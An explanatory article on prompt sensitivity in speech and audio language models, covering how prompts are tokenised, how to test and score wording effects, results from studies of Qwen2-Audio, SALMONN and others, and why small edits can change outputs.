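# Prompt brittleness in speech and audio language models: why small prompt changes alter the output

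## What an audio model's prompt is and what counts as a small change

An audio language model is a language model joined to an audio encoder, the component that turns sound into numbers. It takes a recording and an instruction and answers in text, for example with a transcript, a translation, the name of an emotion or a decision about whether two voices belong to the same person. In earlier speech systems, a recogniser transcribed the words and a second program worked from the transcript alone, without the tone of voice. An audio language model instead passes a representation of the sound to its language model. It also needs no separate program for each task, because the instruction specifies the task in ordinary language.

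The wording of that instruction can affect the answer even when the recording and the request stay the same. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much outputs vary when the prompt changes but the task does not. *Prompt brittleness* is high prompt sensitivity, where a small change in the prompt changes the output a lot. "Prompt" here covers everything the model gets besides the recording to be analysed: the instruction, any list of permitted answers, any request about format, and the text that software adds around them. The prompt is usually written, though some models also accept spoken instructions.

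### One request on its way through the model

A prompt might pair a few seconds of recorded speech with the request "What emotion does the speaker express?", and the two enter the model by different routes. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into feature extraction, fusion of sound and text, and inference by the language model. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic structure, with an acoustic encoder, a projector and a language model.

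The encoder divides the recording into short frames and computes a vector, a list of D numbers, for each one, so a recording of T frames becomes a table of T rows and D columns. Many models use the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser. Qwen2-Audio, an open model used in several of the experiments on prompt wording, has the encoder from Whisper large-v3. SALMONN, another open model in those experiments, combines a Whisper encoder with a second one, BEATs.

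A small trained network called the projector maps these vectors into the language model's input space so that the language model can use them. In Qwen2-Audio, the projector averages neighbouring frames, which shortens the sequence, and then applies a single linear layer. SALMONN instead uses a more elaborate network called a Q-Former.

Some systems instead replace each frame's vector with the number of an entry in a learned codebook, so speech arrives as a string of discrete units, much as text does. Luo and colleagues note that the codebook may discard acoustic detail, while continuous vectors keep more of the tone of voice (which a question about emotion depends on) but leave more room for deliberate tampering with the sound.

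A tokeniser splits the written request into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which is used to look up its vector in a table that the model learned in training. The audio and text vectors then form a single sequence, which the language model processes.

At the end of the sequence the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

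P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The distribution is flatter when the temperature τ is high and more peaked when it is low. The decoding software then picks a token, perhaps "Sad". If the answer is longer than one token, the software appends each token to the sequence and the model computes new scores, until the software picks a token that marks the end.

The typed question is only part of the text in that sequence. Before the question reaches the tokeniser, software inserts it into a chat template, a fixed format the model was trained on. The template typically contains a system message (a standing instruction about how to behave), markers for the start and end of the user's turn, a placeholder for the recording and a marker that opens the model's reply. An application may also add a list of emotions or an instruction to answer in one word. Users usually see only the question and the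 reply.

Templates and recommended instructions differ from model to model. For transcription, Peng and colleagues used each developer's official prompts. SALMONN's is a one-sentence instruction to put the speech in written form. Qwen2.5-Omni, a later relative of Qwen2-Audio, also handles images and video. Its prompt comes with a system message, forbids follow-up questions, specifies a pair of tags to enclose the answer, and includes a worked example. So a person who types the same sentence into two products gives the two models different prompts. A developer who edits the template also changes the prompt for every user at once, without users noticing. Unlike an invisible character, though, the edit can be read by anyone who opens the file.

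### Four kinds of change

Some prompt changes make a changed answer more worrying than others. It helps to sort them by what a person would notice.

| Kind | Example, starting from "What emotion does the speaker express?" | What a person notices |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | A zero-width space, which has no visible form, inside the word "emotion"; in a spoken request, an alteration too faint to hear | Nothing |
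| Barely noticeable | No capital at the start, no question mark, two spaces in place of one | A slip, on close reading |
| Meaning-preserving | "Which emotion is the speaker expressing?"; or, where the prompt lists options, "Sad or Happy" in place of "Happy or Sad" | Other words, same request |
| Meaning-changing | An added "Choose Happy, Sad, Angry or Neutral"; an added "You are a psychologist"; a demand for the answer as structured data | A different request |

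Changes to case, punctuation and spacing also preserve meaning, so "meaning-preserving" in the broad sense covers both middle rows of the table. The rows are separate because people overlook these changes but notice those in the other row. An inaudible change to the recording being analyzed is strictly a change to the input, not the prompt, but it raises the same concern about differences that no person can detect.

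Deciding whether two prompts are equivalent takes judgement, as the seven versions of each instruction written by Peng and colleagues show. Their default prompt for emotion is "Recognize the emotion, in one word: Happy, Sad, Angry or Neutral:". The punctuation variant replaces the final colon with a full stop, and the capitalised variant puts the instruction in capitals but leaves the four emotion names unchanged. The long version asks for accurate detection of the emotional state in the recording. The short version begins "Do SER", using the field's abbreviation for speech emotion recognition, so it is a paraphrase only for a reader who knows the abbreviation, and possibly only for a model whose training data contained it. The lower-case version of their transcription prompt, as printed, also misspells "recognize" as "recoginize", so it differs from the default in more than case.

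Researchers disagree in practice about which edits change a prompt's meaning. *AHAMask* (2025), a study of ways to specify a task without any written instruction, counts adding a list of possible classes as one of its prompt variations, and sums up the results as sensitivity to instructions "with the same intention". The intention may be the same, but the list restricts the permitted answers, so a model that would have answered "bored" no longer can if that class is not listed. The list may also change the model's behaviour in other ways. In *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), older models given a list of candidate labels responded with most of them, so they missed almost no correct labels but named a great many wrong ones. That is a serious defect, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a missing comma.

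Adding a persona also counts as a substantive change to the prompt. Research on text models has found that telling a model to pose as an expert improves its answers to specialist questions, so there is reason to expect a persona to change the output, and such a change is hardly a sign of brittleness.

A notation from Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ISA-Bench*, a test of nine audio language models, makes the distinction easier to apply. They write an instruction as

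I = D({t₁, …, t_N}, F)

where the t's are the subtasks, N is how many there are, F is the required output format and D is the wording that expresses all of it. If only D changes, the request stays the same. If F or N changes, the model has a new job, such as returning structured data or transcribing the speech and naming the emotion in a single reply. Li and colleagues count all three under "instruction sensitivity". That is reasonable for a benchmark of general reliability, but their overall scores then mix small changes with substantial ones, and only the results for D bear directly on brittleness.

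### Equal to a reader, different as tokens

A tokeniser can encode "emotion", "Emotion" and "EMOTION" as different tokens, even though a reader sees the same word. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes byte-pair encoding, a widely used method that starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in its training text into a new vocabulary item. Common strings therefore become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Lower-case "emotion" may well be one token, while "EMOTION", which is much rarer in ordinary text, may be two or three. The token numbers do not record that both spell the same word, so the model had to learn any connection between them from examples.

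The same goes for spaces, punctuation and invisible characters. Some tokenisers preserve white space, so a doubled space can yield a different token. A zero-width space is invisible on screen but is still a character in the text. Unless an earlier step removes it, it reaches the tokeniser and can split a familiar word into unfamiliar parts. Two prompts that look identical in print can therefore reach the model as different sequences of numbers.

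To isolate such an effect, researchers have to keep everything else constant. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) does this by changing the case of a chosen stretch of text while keeping the words, order, punctuation and spacing the same, and repeats the test on 13 models whose tokenisers treat case differently. These models work with text and images, not sound. Audio language models also have text tokenisers, so the reasoning applies to their written prompts too, though the size of any effect may differ.

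Small changes to a spoken instruction are differences in voice, pace, accent or background noise. The instruction has no capitals or commas to vary, and it never passes through the text tokeniser.

### Other reasons for a different answer

Changing a prompt's tokens does not always change the answer. The answer can also vary when the prompt and recording stay the same, because decoding often involves chance. If the decoding software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt and recording should give the same reply, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Many systems instead pick each token at random in proportion to its probability because, as Kaddour and colleagues explain, always generating the likeliest text tends to produce unnatural prose.

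Suppose a model gives "Neutral" a probability of 0.41 and "Sad" 0.39 (the figures are invented). If the model samples its answer at random, the same prompt will return each of them about four times in ten, and someone who tries two wordings once each may mistake chance for prompt sensitivity. If it always picks the most probable token, it will answer "Neutral" every time. If deleting a question mark then shifts the two probabilities to 0.39 and 0.41, the answer becomes "Sad" every time. This change is prompt sensitivity, even though the shift inside the model was very small.

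A model can also do the task but break the requested format. For example, "The speaker is male" could be correct but would fail an instruction to answer with the single word "Male". Peng and colleagues treat this as a separate failure. They measure the instruction-following rate, which is the share of outputs in the required format, and a compliance-aware score, which counts all other outputs as empty.

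Their results for Qwen2.5-Omni show why both figures are needed. When the model had to name the speaker's gender, switching from the default prompt to a capitalised one cut its compliance-aware accuracy from 51.87 to 2.10 per cent and its instruction-following rate from 68.85 to 2.94 per cent. Dividing the accuracy by the instruction-following rate gives the accuracy among replies in the right format, which was about 75 per cent with the default prompt and 71 per cent with the capitalised one. The 71 per cent is rough because it rests on fewer than 80 replies, but most of the drop evidently came from replies in the wrong format. An automatic pipeline can't use the results either way, but the distinction matters to someone asking whether the model can still hear the difference between voices. Capitals also hurt the same model's transcripts, raising the word error rate (the number of wrong,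 missing and added words relative to the correct transcript) from under 5 to over 48 per cent.

A model that cannot do a task may give the same wrong answer to every wording and so look stable, and a few prompts may not be enough to rule this out. On gender recognition, SALMONN's accuracy was between 47 and 49 per cent with six of the seven prompts, no better than chance. Peng and colleagues think it was probably giving the same label every time. With the seventh prompt, which began "Do gender recognition", accuracy reached 76.53 per cent. The first six prompts alone would have suggested that the model could not tell men's voices from women's. Peng and colleagues still describe SALMONN as having exceptionally low instruction sensitivity, which fits its steady scores on transcription and translation much better than its scores on gender recognition.

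### The 2023 claim about audio models

The term "prompt brittleness" goes back at least to July 2023, when Kaddour and colleagues used it as the heading for one of their open problems, though it is unclear whether they coined it. They defined it as variation in a prompt's syntax, often "in ways unintuitive to humans", that can change the output dramatically. Syntax here includes things like length, blanks and the order of examples. The definition was written for models trained on text, and it includes changes a person can easily see, such as swapping two examples, but would not expect to affect the output.

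Latif, Shoukat and colleagues (2023) applied a stronger version of this idea to audio that same year. In *Sparks of Large Audio Models*, a broad survey of large models for speech and music, they wrote that it was "now well known" that a slight change "not perceptible to humans" can disrupt a language model's entire response. They warned of serious consequences in healthcare, finance and law, and added that audio models for speaker identification, speech classification and speech translation are "equally vulnerable to prompt variations".

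The passage gives no measurements for these claims. The sentences about imperceptible changes and speech tasks have no references. The three references after the warning are examples of applications, namely a study of ChatGPT in healthcare, a language model for finance and another for law. The only work on speech that the passage cites for brittleness is an earlier paper by some of the same authors, on using ChatGPT to annotate emotional speech.

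The claim seems to be carried over from work on text. Latif and colleagues cite the review by Kaddour and colleagues elsewhere in their survey, and their list of prompting techniques closely follows its headings. If that was the source, they changed "unintuitive" to "not perceptible", which is not a small change. They did acknowledge in the next paragraph that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored the design and testing of prompts made for speech. If so, nobody could have known how vulnerable the three speech tasks were.

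The claim could still be true. Audio language models contain text models and take text prompts, so it would be surprising if they didn't have the problem at all. But "equally" could mean that audio models are as fragile as text models, or that audio models are equally fragile on all three speech tasks. Evidence for either reading would not show whether imperceptible changes have any effect.

The wording variants tested later in *AHAMask*, *ISA-Bench* and the experiments of Peng and colleagues are all changes a reader can see, so they don't test the effect of imperceptible ones. These tests are also not fully independent, because five of *ISA-Bench*'s ten authors also worked on the survey by Peng and colleagues, and *AHAMask* took its approach to prompt variation from that survey.

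*AHAMask* found SALMONN highly sensitive to wording overall but steadier on translation and on speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. At least for this model, that is evidence against "equally" if the word means equally across tasks. The music study found that rewording a question moved older models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to about 0.10, and its authors regard newer models as less sensitive. Li and colleagues still found considerable sensitivity in 2025 models, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble mainly when the prompt demanded structured output, which changes the request itself. None of these tests covers speaker identification, the first task on the 2023 list.

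## How to test whether wording changes the answer

To test prompt sensitivity, researchers give a model the same recordings several times, change only the prompt, and compare the answers. Published tests of audio models differ in which prompts they try and in what they count as a wrong answer. These choices can change a test's conclusion. For example, two papers with several authors in common reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

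### The procedure

1. Fix the model, the recordings and the decoding. Note the exact version, because a provider can put a new model behind an old name, and keep the chat template and system message the same throughout. Use recordings with known correct answers. Have the software pick the most probable token every time, or use another method that involves no chance.
2. Write a default prompt. The developer's recommended wording is an obvious candidate, but Li and colleagues warn that most published scores come from wordings the models met in training, so they show a model at its best.
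3. Write several variants of each kind: imperceptible, barely noticeable and openly reworded. Change one thing at a time. With only one paraphrase, a poor result could come from a single unlucky word. Compare each variant with the default character by character, so that no accidental misspelling gets in.
4. Ask two or three people who did not write the prompts whether each variant requests the same answer in the same form. Drop any variant they disagree about.
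5. Run every variant on every recording and save the full replies. If different prompts get different recordings, an easy batch of recordings can look like a good prompt.
6. Run the default prompt again several times without changing it. The disagreement among these repeats is the noise baseline.
7. For each kind of change, report the mean score, the score with the worst prompt, the spread (the range or standard deviation) and the share of recordings on which the answers differ.

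Step 4 needs people because software can't reliably judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tests text models on medical questions and picks replacement words by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent meaning. One of its examples replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", which changes the prompt's meaning.

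How far a variant may depart from the default prompt is debatable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. It varies their prompts only with typing errors, added line breaks and swapped synonyms, and treats a fully rephrased prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. That makes sense for a grader whose owner controls the prompt. Users of a public audio product choose their own wording, so its test should include full paraphrases, though a tester should keep those results separate from the results for small changes such as missing commas.

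The repeats in step 6 matter most when the software samples its answers. Take again the invented case in which "Neutral" has a probability of 0.41 and "Sad" 0.39, and give "Angry" the remaining 0.20. Two runs of the identical prompt agree with probability

0.41² + 0.39² + 0.20² = 0.36

so they disagree 64 per cent of the time. Deleting the question mark swaps the first two probabilities. A run with the question mark and a run without it then agree with probability

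2 × 0.41 × 0.39 + 0.20² = 0.36

which again means 64 per cent disagreement. A tester without a noise baseline would blame the question mark for all of it, when it contributed almost nothing. Deterministic decoding, which turns the same small shift into a different answer every time, is the better way to detect small effects, while sampling at the product's own temperature shows what its users will get. It is worth doing both. Under sampling, the figure of interest is the disagreement between prompts minus the disagreement between repeats.

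*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests language models as graders of other models' use of software tools, compares the effects of temperature and prompt structure, though only for text. Across 3,771 records, one grader's alignment score moved by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, but by more than 5 points when the prompt structure changed. The effect of prompt structure was different for another pairing of grader and graded model, and on hard queries even its direction depended on the pairing. The 0.6-point figure is a difference between averages, so many individual grades could have changed in both directions and cancelled out. A noise baseline should therefore count changed answers as well.

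### Scoring replies in the wrong format

The instruction-following rate is

IFR = v / n

where n is the number of recordings and v the number of replies in the requested format. A program can easily check a one-word label. Transcripts are harder, because nobody knows in advance what a valid one will contain. Peng and colleagues generally count a transcript with more than two inserted words as a failure to follow the instruction, since an opening such as "The transcription is" adds three. Li and colleagues use the same limit together with a ceiling on the word error rate. With such a rule, a model that turns background noise into three extra words loses marks for disobedience when it has really made a recognition error.

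The compliance-aware score, in which invalid replies count as empty, is

M_IF = (1/n) × [ Σ m(gᵢ, hᵢ) over valid replies + Σ m(gᵢ, ∅) over invalid replies ]

Here gᵢ is the correct answer for recording i, hᵢ is the model's reply, m is the ordinary score for the task and ∅ is the empty string. An empty string scores zero on accuracy and on BLEU, a translation score based on word sequences shared with a reference translation. It has a word error rate of 100 per cent because every word is missing. For accuracy, the formula reduces to the instruction-following rate multiplied by the accuracy among valid replies.

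Suppose a tester runs two prompts on 100 clips, each with a known emotion.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 100 | 80 |
| Correct answers | 70 | 60 |
| Instruction-following rate | 100% | 80% |
| Compliance-aware accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy among valid answers | 70% | 75% |

Prompt B is worse on one measure of accuracy and better on the other, which can happen even if the model recognises emotion equally well under both prompts. Prompt B may produce one-word answers for clear voices but invalid sentences, such as "The speaker sounds tired, possibly sad", for ambiguous ones. If prompt A got 60 of the 80 clear clips and 10 of the 20 ambiguous ones right, the two prompts did equally well on the clear clips, and prompt B reaches 75 per cent only because its invalid answers to the ambiguous clips are excluded.

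The totals are also compatible with a real improvement. Prompt A might have got all 20 of the other clips right but only 50 of the 80, and prompt B would then have done better on the clips it answered validly. To find out, the tester has to compare the prompts on the clips that got valid answers under both. The compliance-aware score can't distinguish these cases because it gives zero to both a wrong label and a correct label inside a sentence.

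To combine tasks with different units, Li and colleagues use a relative score, which Peng and colleagues had introduced to compare models across tasks:

RPS = model's score / best score, when higher is better
RPS = best score / model's score, when lower is better

The scores are compliance-aware, and the best score is the highest (or, for word error rate, the lowest) that any tested model achieved. A relative score of 1 therefore means that a model did best, not that it is insensitive to wording. Because Li and colleagues choose the best score separately for each task and each of their three dimensions of change, the relative scores would not change if moving from new wordings to new output formats halved every model's accuracy. The formula for word error rate also magnifies small differences between models that transcribe well. A word error rate of 4 per cent against a best of 2 gives 0.5,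 whereas an accuracy of 96 per cent against a best of 98 gives 0.98.

### Comparing answers clip by clip

Two prompts can have equal accuracy and still disagree often. If each gets 30 of 100 clips wrong and the errors don't overlap, the answers differ on 60 clips. If the model gives the same wrong labels to the same 30 clips with both prompts, the answers never differ. Mean and worst-prompt accuracy are 70 per cent and the spread is zero in both cases, even though only 40 clips in the first case get the right answer with both prompts.

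Comparing the prompts clip by clip also helps show whether a difference in accuracy is due to chance in which clips were chosen. In the table above, prompt A got ten more clips right than prompt B. Suppose A alone was right on ten clips and B alone on none. If neither prompt were better, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 500 tests. If instead A alone was right on 35 clips and B alone on 25, the difference would still be ten, but a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in four tests.

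Consistency across variants turns this comparison into one number. For K prompts, it is the share of prompt pairs that get the same answer, averaged over the clips:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (pairs of prompts with the same answer to clip i) / (K(K − 1)/2)

In the example with equal accuracies, C is 0.4 when the errors don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. Consistency doesn't measure correctness, so a model that answers "Male" to every recording scores 1. Some agreement also comes from chance, especially with only two or three possible labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with κ = (C − C₀)/(1 − C₀), where C is the agreement between two prompts and C₀ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is undefined for the model that always answers "Male", because C and C₀ are then both 1. Exact comparison is too strict for transcripts, which can differ by a single word, so it is better to compute the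 word error rate of one transcript against another.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, work with the probabilities behind the printed answer. They object to measuring sensitivity by accuracy alone because it treats a model that repeats one wrong answer like a model that gives a new wrong answer to every prompt. Their index measures how much the probability of a reply changes when a variant replaces the prompt that produced it. For N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N and the replies y₁ to y_N, the sensitivity on one item is

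ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in reply yⱼ. POSIX is the average of ψ over all items. In an audio test, each x would include the recording. A value of 0 means that the probabilities don't move, and a value of about 0.7 corresponds to a doubling or halving per token.

Chatterjee and colleagues tried the index on eight text models with 20 spelling-error variants, 20 template variants and 20 paraphrases of each request. For Llama-2-7b on multiple-choice questions, the index was 0.083 for spelling errors, 0.160 for paraphrases and 1.12 for template changes. The last figure corresponds to a threefold change in probability per token. For open-ended requests, paraphrases usually had the largest effect. Testers therefore have good reason to report each kind of change separately, because a single average would depend on how many variants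 of each kind they wrote.

By design, POSIX does not measure correctness, and a high value does not necessarily mean that the answer changes. When "Neutral" and "Sad" swap probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, the most probable answer changes, yet ψ is only 0.05. If the probability of "Neutral" instead falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer stays the same, but ψ is 0.46. The index also needs token probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not release. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, so testing 21 prompts on 1,241 clips would take about 547,000 comparisons.

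### Three tests of audio models

Peng and colleagues ran the simplest of the three main experiments. They tested Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN on transcription, English-to-Chinese translation, emotion recognition and gender recognition. For each task, they used the seven versions of the instruction described earlier: a default, three changes of case or punctuation, and three paraphrases of different lengths. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the seven compliance-aware scores.

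With one prompt per variant, this design cannot separate the effect of length, for example, from the effect of the particular words in the long version. The standard deviation also doesn't show whether scores vary across all the prompts or one prompt is an outlier. For Qwen2-Audio on translation it was 5.68, with six of the seven BLEU scores within two points of each other and the seventh 15 points below them. A user needs to know about that one prompt, so step 7 includes the worst case as well as the spread.

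The wording test in *AHAMask* covers one model, SALMONN, in more depth. It adds three tasks: speaker verification, captioning of general sounds, and transcription of two people talking at once. The researchers started with a general instruction for each task, then changed its letter case or punctuation, or had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short, medium and long paraphrases modelled on examples they provided. For tasks with fixed answers, they also added the list of permitted labels, which changes the request itself. They wrote five prompts for each type of change except case. The model generated its replies using beam search, which keeps the most promising partial replies at each step (four in this test) and involves no randomness, so differences in the scores came from the instructions alone.

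Longer and more complex instructions almost always made SALMONN's results worse. This was a relatively easy test because SALMONN had been trained on all seven tasks and had seemed steadier than Qwen2-Audio in the researchers' preliminary runs. Results would probably vary more with wording on a less familiar task or with another model.

*ISA-Bench* is the broadest of the three, with nine models and five single tasks: transcription, translation, emotion, gender and captioning. GPT-4 rewrote parts of a default instruction to produce the variants, which fall into three dimensions:

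- The description dimension changes case, punctuation and complexity, and adds deliberate errors of grammar and spelling.
- The format dimension asks for the bare answer, for upper or lower case, for a fixed prefix, suffix or pair of tags, or for JSON, a notation for structured data that other programs can read.
- The subtask dimension combines two or three of transcription, emotion and gender in a single request, in every possible order.

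Among the nine models, DeSTA2.5-Audio followed instructions best overall, which Li and colleagues credit to its compliance-focused training. GPT-4o-Audio often added commentary to its answers. None of the leading models was best throughout. Qwen2-Audio, for example, did best on transcription when the description changed but worst when the format changed. Every model for which Li and colleagues break down the combined-task results did worse on combined tasks than on the same tasks alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble with JSON also lowered its scores on combined tasks.

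The overall ranking needs some caution because the models were not all tested on the same tasks. Kimi-Audio was not tested on translation, nor WavLLM on captioning. GPT-4o-Audio does not identify a speaker's gender, so it was left out of that task and every combined request. Li and colleagues also summarize each model by the area its scores enclose on a radar plot with one spoke per class of change, and point out that even the best models reach only about half of the maximum. This measure makes the scores look lower than they are, because area grows with the square of the scores. A model that scored 0.71 on every spoke would enclose half the area.

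The two papers disagree about Qwen2.5-Omni. Peng and colleagues found it relatively sensitive and thought its multimedia design might be partly responsible, while Li and colleagues describe its sensitivity as relatively low in *ISA-Bench*. The papers used different prompts and calculated their scores differently. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, upper-case prompts caused much of the drop in performance and lower-case prompts caused hardly any. *ISA-Bench* averages the two into one score, so a severe failure with capitals would look about half as bad. It also compares the model with eight others rather than two. Its "low sensitivity" is relative to those models, so a developer whose software sends prompts in capitals could still get unusable output.

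### Whether rigid marking creates the sensitivity

Some researchers think that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how replies are scored. A scoring program that looks for the letter "B" at the start of a reply will mark "The answer is B" as an error. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tests this on text models by having a language model judge whether each reply is correct instead. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 among open models, where 1 means that two prompts rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Accuracy also varied less from prompt to prompt and was higher on average, so the scoring programs had been marking some correct answers as wrong.

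The result is a serious warning about older text benchmarks, but the rank correlation only measures whether models keep their order, and a user wants to know whether wording changes the answer. The ranking would stay the same if a comma lowered every model's score by ten points, or if each model missed different questions under each prompt but the same number of them. *Flaw or Artifact?* also finds that well-designed matching programs show about as little sensitivity to wording as the language-model judge, so the problem is careless matching rather than automatic matching in general.

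For audio models, part of the objection clearly holds. *ISA-Bench* accepts a JSON reply only if a standard Python function can read it, and that function rejects a good answer if even one introductory word precedes it. When Li and colleagues specially repaired Gemini's JSON replies, its area score rose to 80.0, evidently a percentage, while the best unrepaired models reached about half of the maximum. Much of Gemini's apparent weakness therefore came from the format of its replies. Peng and colleagues found similar evidence for Qwen2-Audio, whose accuracy on emotion varied by less than four points across the seven prompts when every reply was in the right format.

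SALMONN's accuracy on emotion varied by ten points across the same prompts, although all its replies were also valid. Its gender recognition jumped with one of the seven prompts, and nearly all of those replies were valid too. More lenient scoring could not remove these differences, because the model had output different labels.

*AHAMask* checks this more directly. The researchers asked SALMONN to give a transcript and the speaker's gender in one reply, and tested three reply formats. They first scored only the valid replies. Then they had GPT-4o-mini, a text model, put the invalid replies into the requested format, leaving any missing part blank, and scored all the replies. The middle column below counts invalid replies as wrong by multiplying the published rate of valid replies by the gender accuracy among them.

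| Requested format | Valid replies | Gender accuracy before repair | Gender accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, then transcript | 98.59% | 67.1% | 67.33% |
| Transcript, then gender | 16.03% | 7.4% | 12.25% |
| JSON | 69.16% | 35.3% | 36.83% |

Repair added less than five points in every row. Even after repair, asking for the gender second instead of first lowered the score by 55 points, mainly because SALMONN tended to leave out part of the answer. This prompt changes the requested output, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of commas or capitals, but it shows that an invalid reply can be a real failure to do the task.

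The transcripts from the same experiment fit the objection better. With the transcript first, the word error rate was 29.36 per cent among the valid replies and 6.10 per cent among all replies after repair. (The paper's text wrongly states that repair made every metric worse, but it lowered the word error rate here.) The few valid replies contained unusually bad transcripts, the reverse of the selection in the example with 100 clips. Scoring only valid replies can therefore make results look either better or worse than they are.

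A language-model judge is not a neutral replacement, because it has a prompt too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent prompts, with 20 trials on each of ten questions. One judge's majority preference was the same under both prompts for eight questions, and the other's was the same for seven. Ten questions are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that rewording a judge's prompt can change which answer it prefers. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a judge to reduce prompt sensitivity should measure how sensitive the judge is.

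The choice of marking method may matter less when the permitted answers are a short list. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested about 30 audio models on recognising activities such as floor sweeping from their sounds. On questions with listed options, a language-model judge and a program that tolerates small spelling differences gave nearly identical results. The study did not test whether rewording a question changed the answer, so it is evidence only about marking. The judge agreed with human annotators on 90.2 per cent of a sample of these answers. That error rate could obscure a prompt effect of only four points, unless the judge makes the same mistakes under every prompt. For emotion or gender labels, a tolerant matching program costs less to run, gives the same mark every time and has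 no prompt of its own to vary.

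## Why a small change can alter the output

Marking answers carefully removes only part of the measured sensitivity, so some of the cause must lie inside the model. The five candidate explanations are largely compatible. An edit changes the tokens, and therefore the vectors the language model computes and the scores of the possible answers. When two answers score almost the same, a small change can reverse their order. In a long reply, the new word then affects every word after it. Training influences how far the scores move, because a model may have been trained on only a few phrasings of a request, or may favour certain labels so strongly that the audio barely affects its answer.

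Some of the evidence for these explanations comes from audio models and some only from text models. A few steps in the explanations rest on reasoning alone.

### Different characters, different vectors

With deterministic decoding, two prompts that produce the same tokens get the same answer, so an edit to a written prompt can change the answer only if it changes the tokens. This follows from how the models work, but finding out how much harm a particular edit does takes experiments.

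*AHAMask* reports that putting the transcription instruction in capitals raised the word error rate of SALMONN, an audio model, to 12 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the ordinary instruction. The model more often repeated itself or output upper-case phonemes (symbols for speech sounds) instead of words. The experiment does not show how the capitals caused this. They may have split familiar words into rare tokens, or the model may have learned from its training text that capitals tend to follow capitals. The upper-case output hints at the second explanation.

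In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how far an edit to a text model's prompt moves the hidden state, the vector that a layer computes at a position in the sequence. They made one to three edits of a single kind: typing errors, surface changes such as a doubled space or a letter in the wrong case, or synonym swaps. In most of their tests on 11 models, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest and synonyms least. They think this is because a typing error breaks up a familiar word, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

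Rephrasing a prompt can still alter the output. Swapping one to three words leaves nearly the whole sentence in place, but in Chatterjee and colleagues' multiple-choice test of Llama-2-7b, paraphrases of whole requests had more effect than spelling errors. Liu and Chu compared synonym swaps with edits that shift or reorder the tokens, but their main text and appendix report opposite results.

### A narrow margin between two answers

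Suppose a model gives "happy" a score of 2.1 and "neutral" a score of 2.0, with every other answer far behind. At a temperature of 1, these scores become probabilities of about 52% for "happy" and 48% for "neutral". If rewording the prompt raises the score for "neutral" by 0.2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the two probabilities swap, and a model that always outputs the most likely answer changes from "happy" to "neutral".

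1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)) = 52.5 per cent

and "neutral" 47.5 per cent. If a new wording shifts the difference between the scores by 0.2, so that "neutral" leads by 0.1, the percentages swap. Software that always picks the most probable token now outputs "neutral" every time. Had the scores been 4.0 and 2.0, the same shift would have lowered "happy" only from 88 to 86 per cent and left the answer alone.

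If narrow margins are the cause, a harmless rewording should change the answers mainly on ambiguous clips. It would correct some answers and make others wrong, so accuracy might barely change. Narrow margins are a poor explanation for a collapse such as Qwen2.5-Omni's on gender recognition with a capitalised prompt, because small shifts would cause it only if nearly every clip had been close to the decision boundary and on the same side of it.

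In any model that picks the top-scoring token, a small change in the scores can alter the output when the top two are close. For audio models, this explanation is a conjecture. It depends on whether their top scores are often close, and whether the answers that change are the ones with close scores. *AHAMask* can't settle this because it reports accuracy and error rates, not the gaps between scores. Anyone with access to the scores could test it.

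### The first-order account

Liu and Chu also try to explain what determines the size of the shift. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at the same layer, and let y be a possible next token. The remaining layers turn a hidden state into a probability for y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

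The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the change, as far as the approximation holds:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the two hidden states are 3 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.3. It changes that much only if the hidden state moves along the gradient, and a move at right angles to the gradient has no effect.

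The same approximation works for the margin between two labels. Let g(h) be the score of "happy" minus the score of "neutral". The answer changes when ∇g(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀) falls below −g(h₀), which is −0.1 in the example above.

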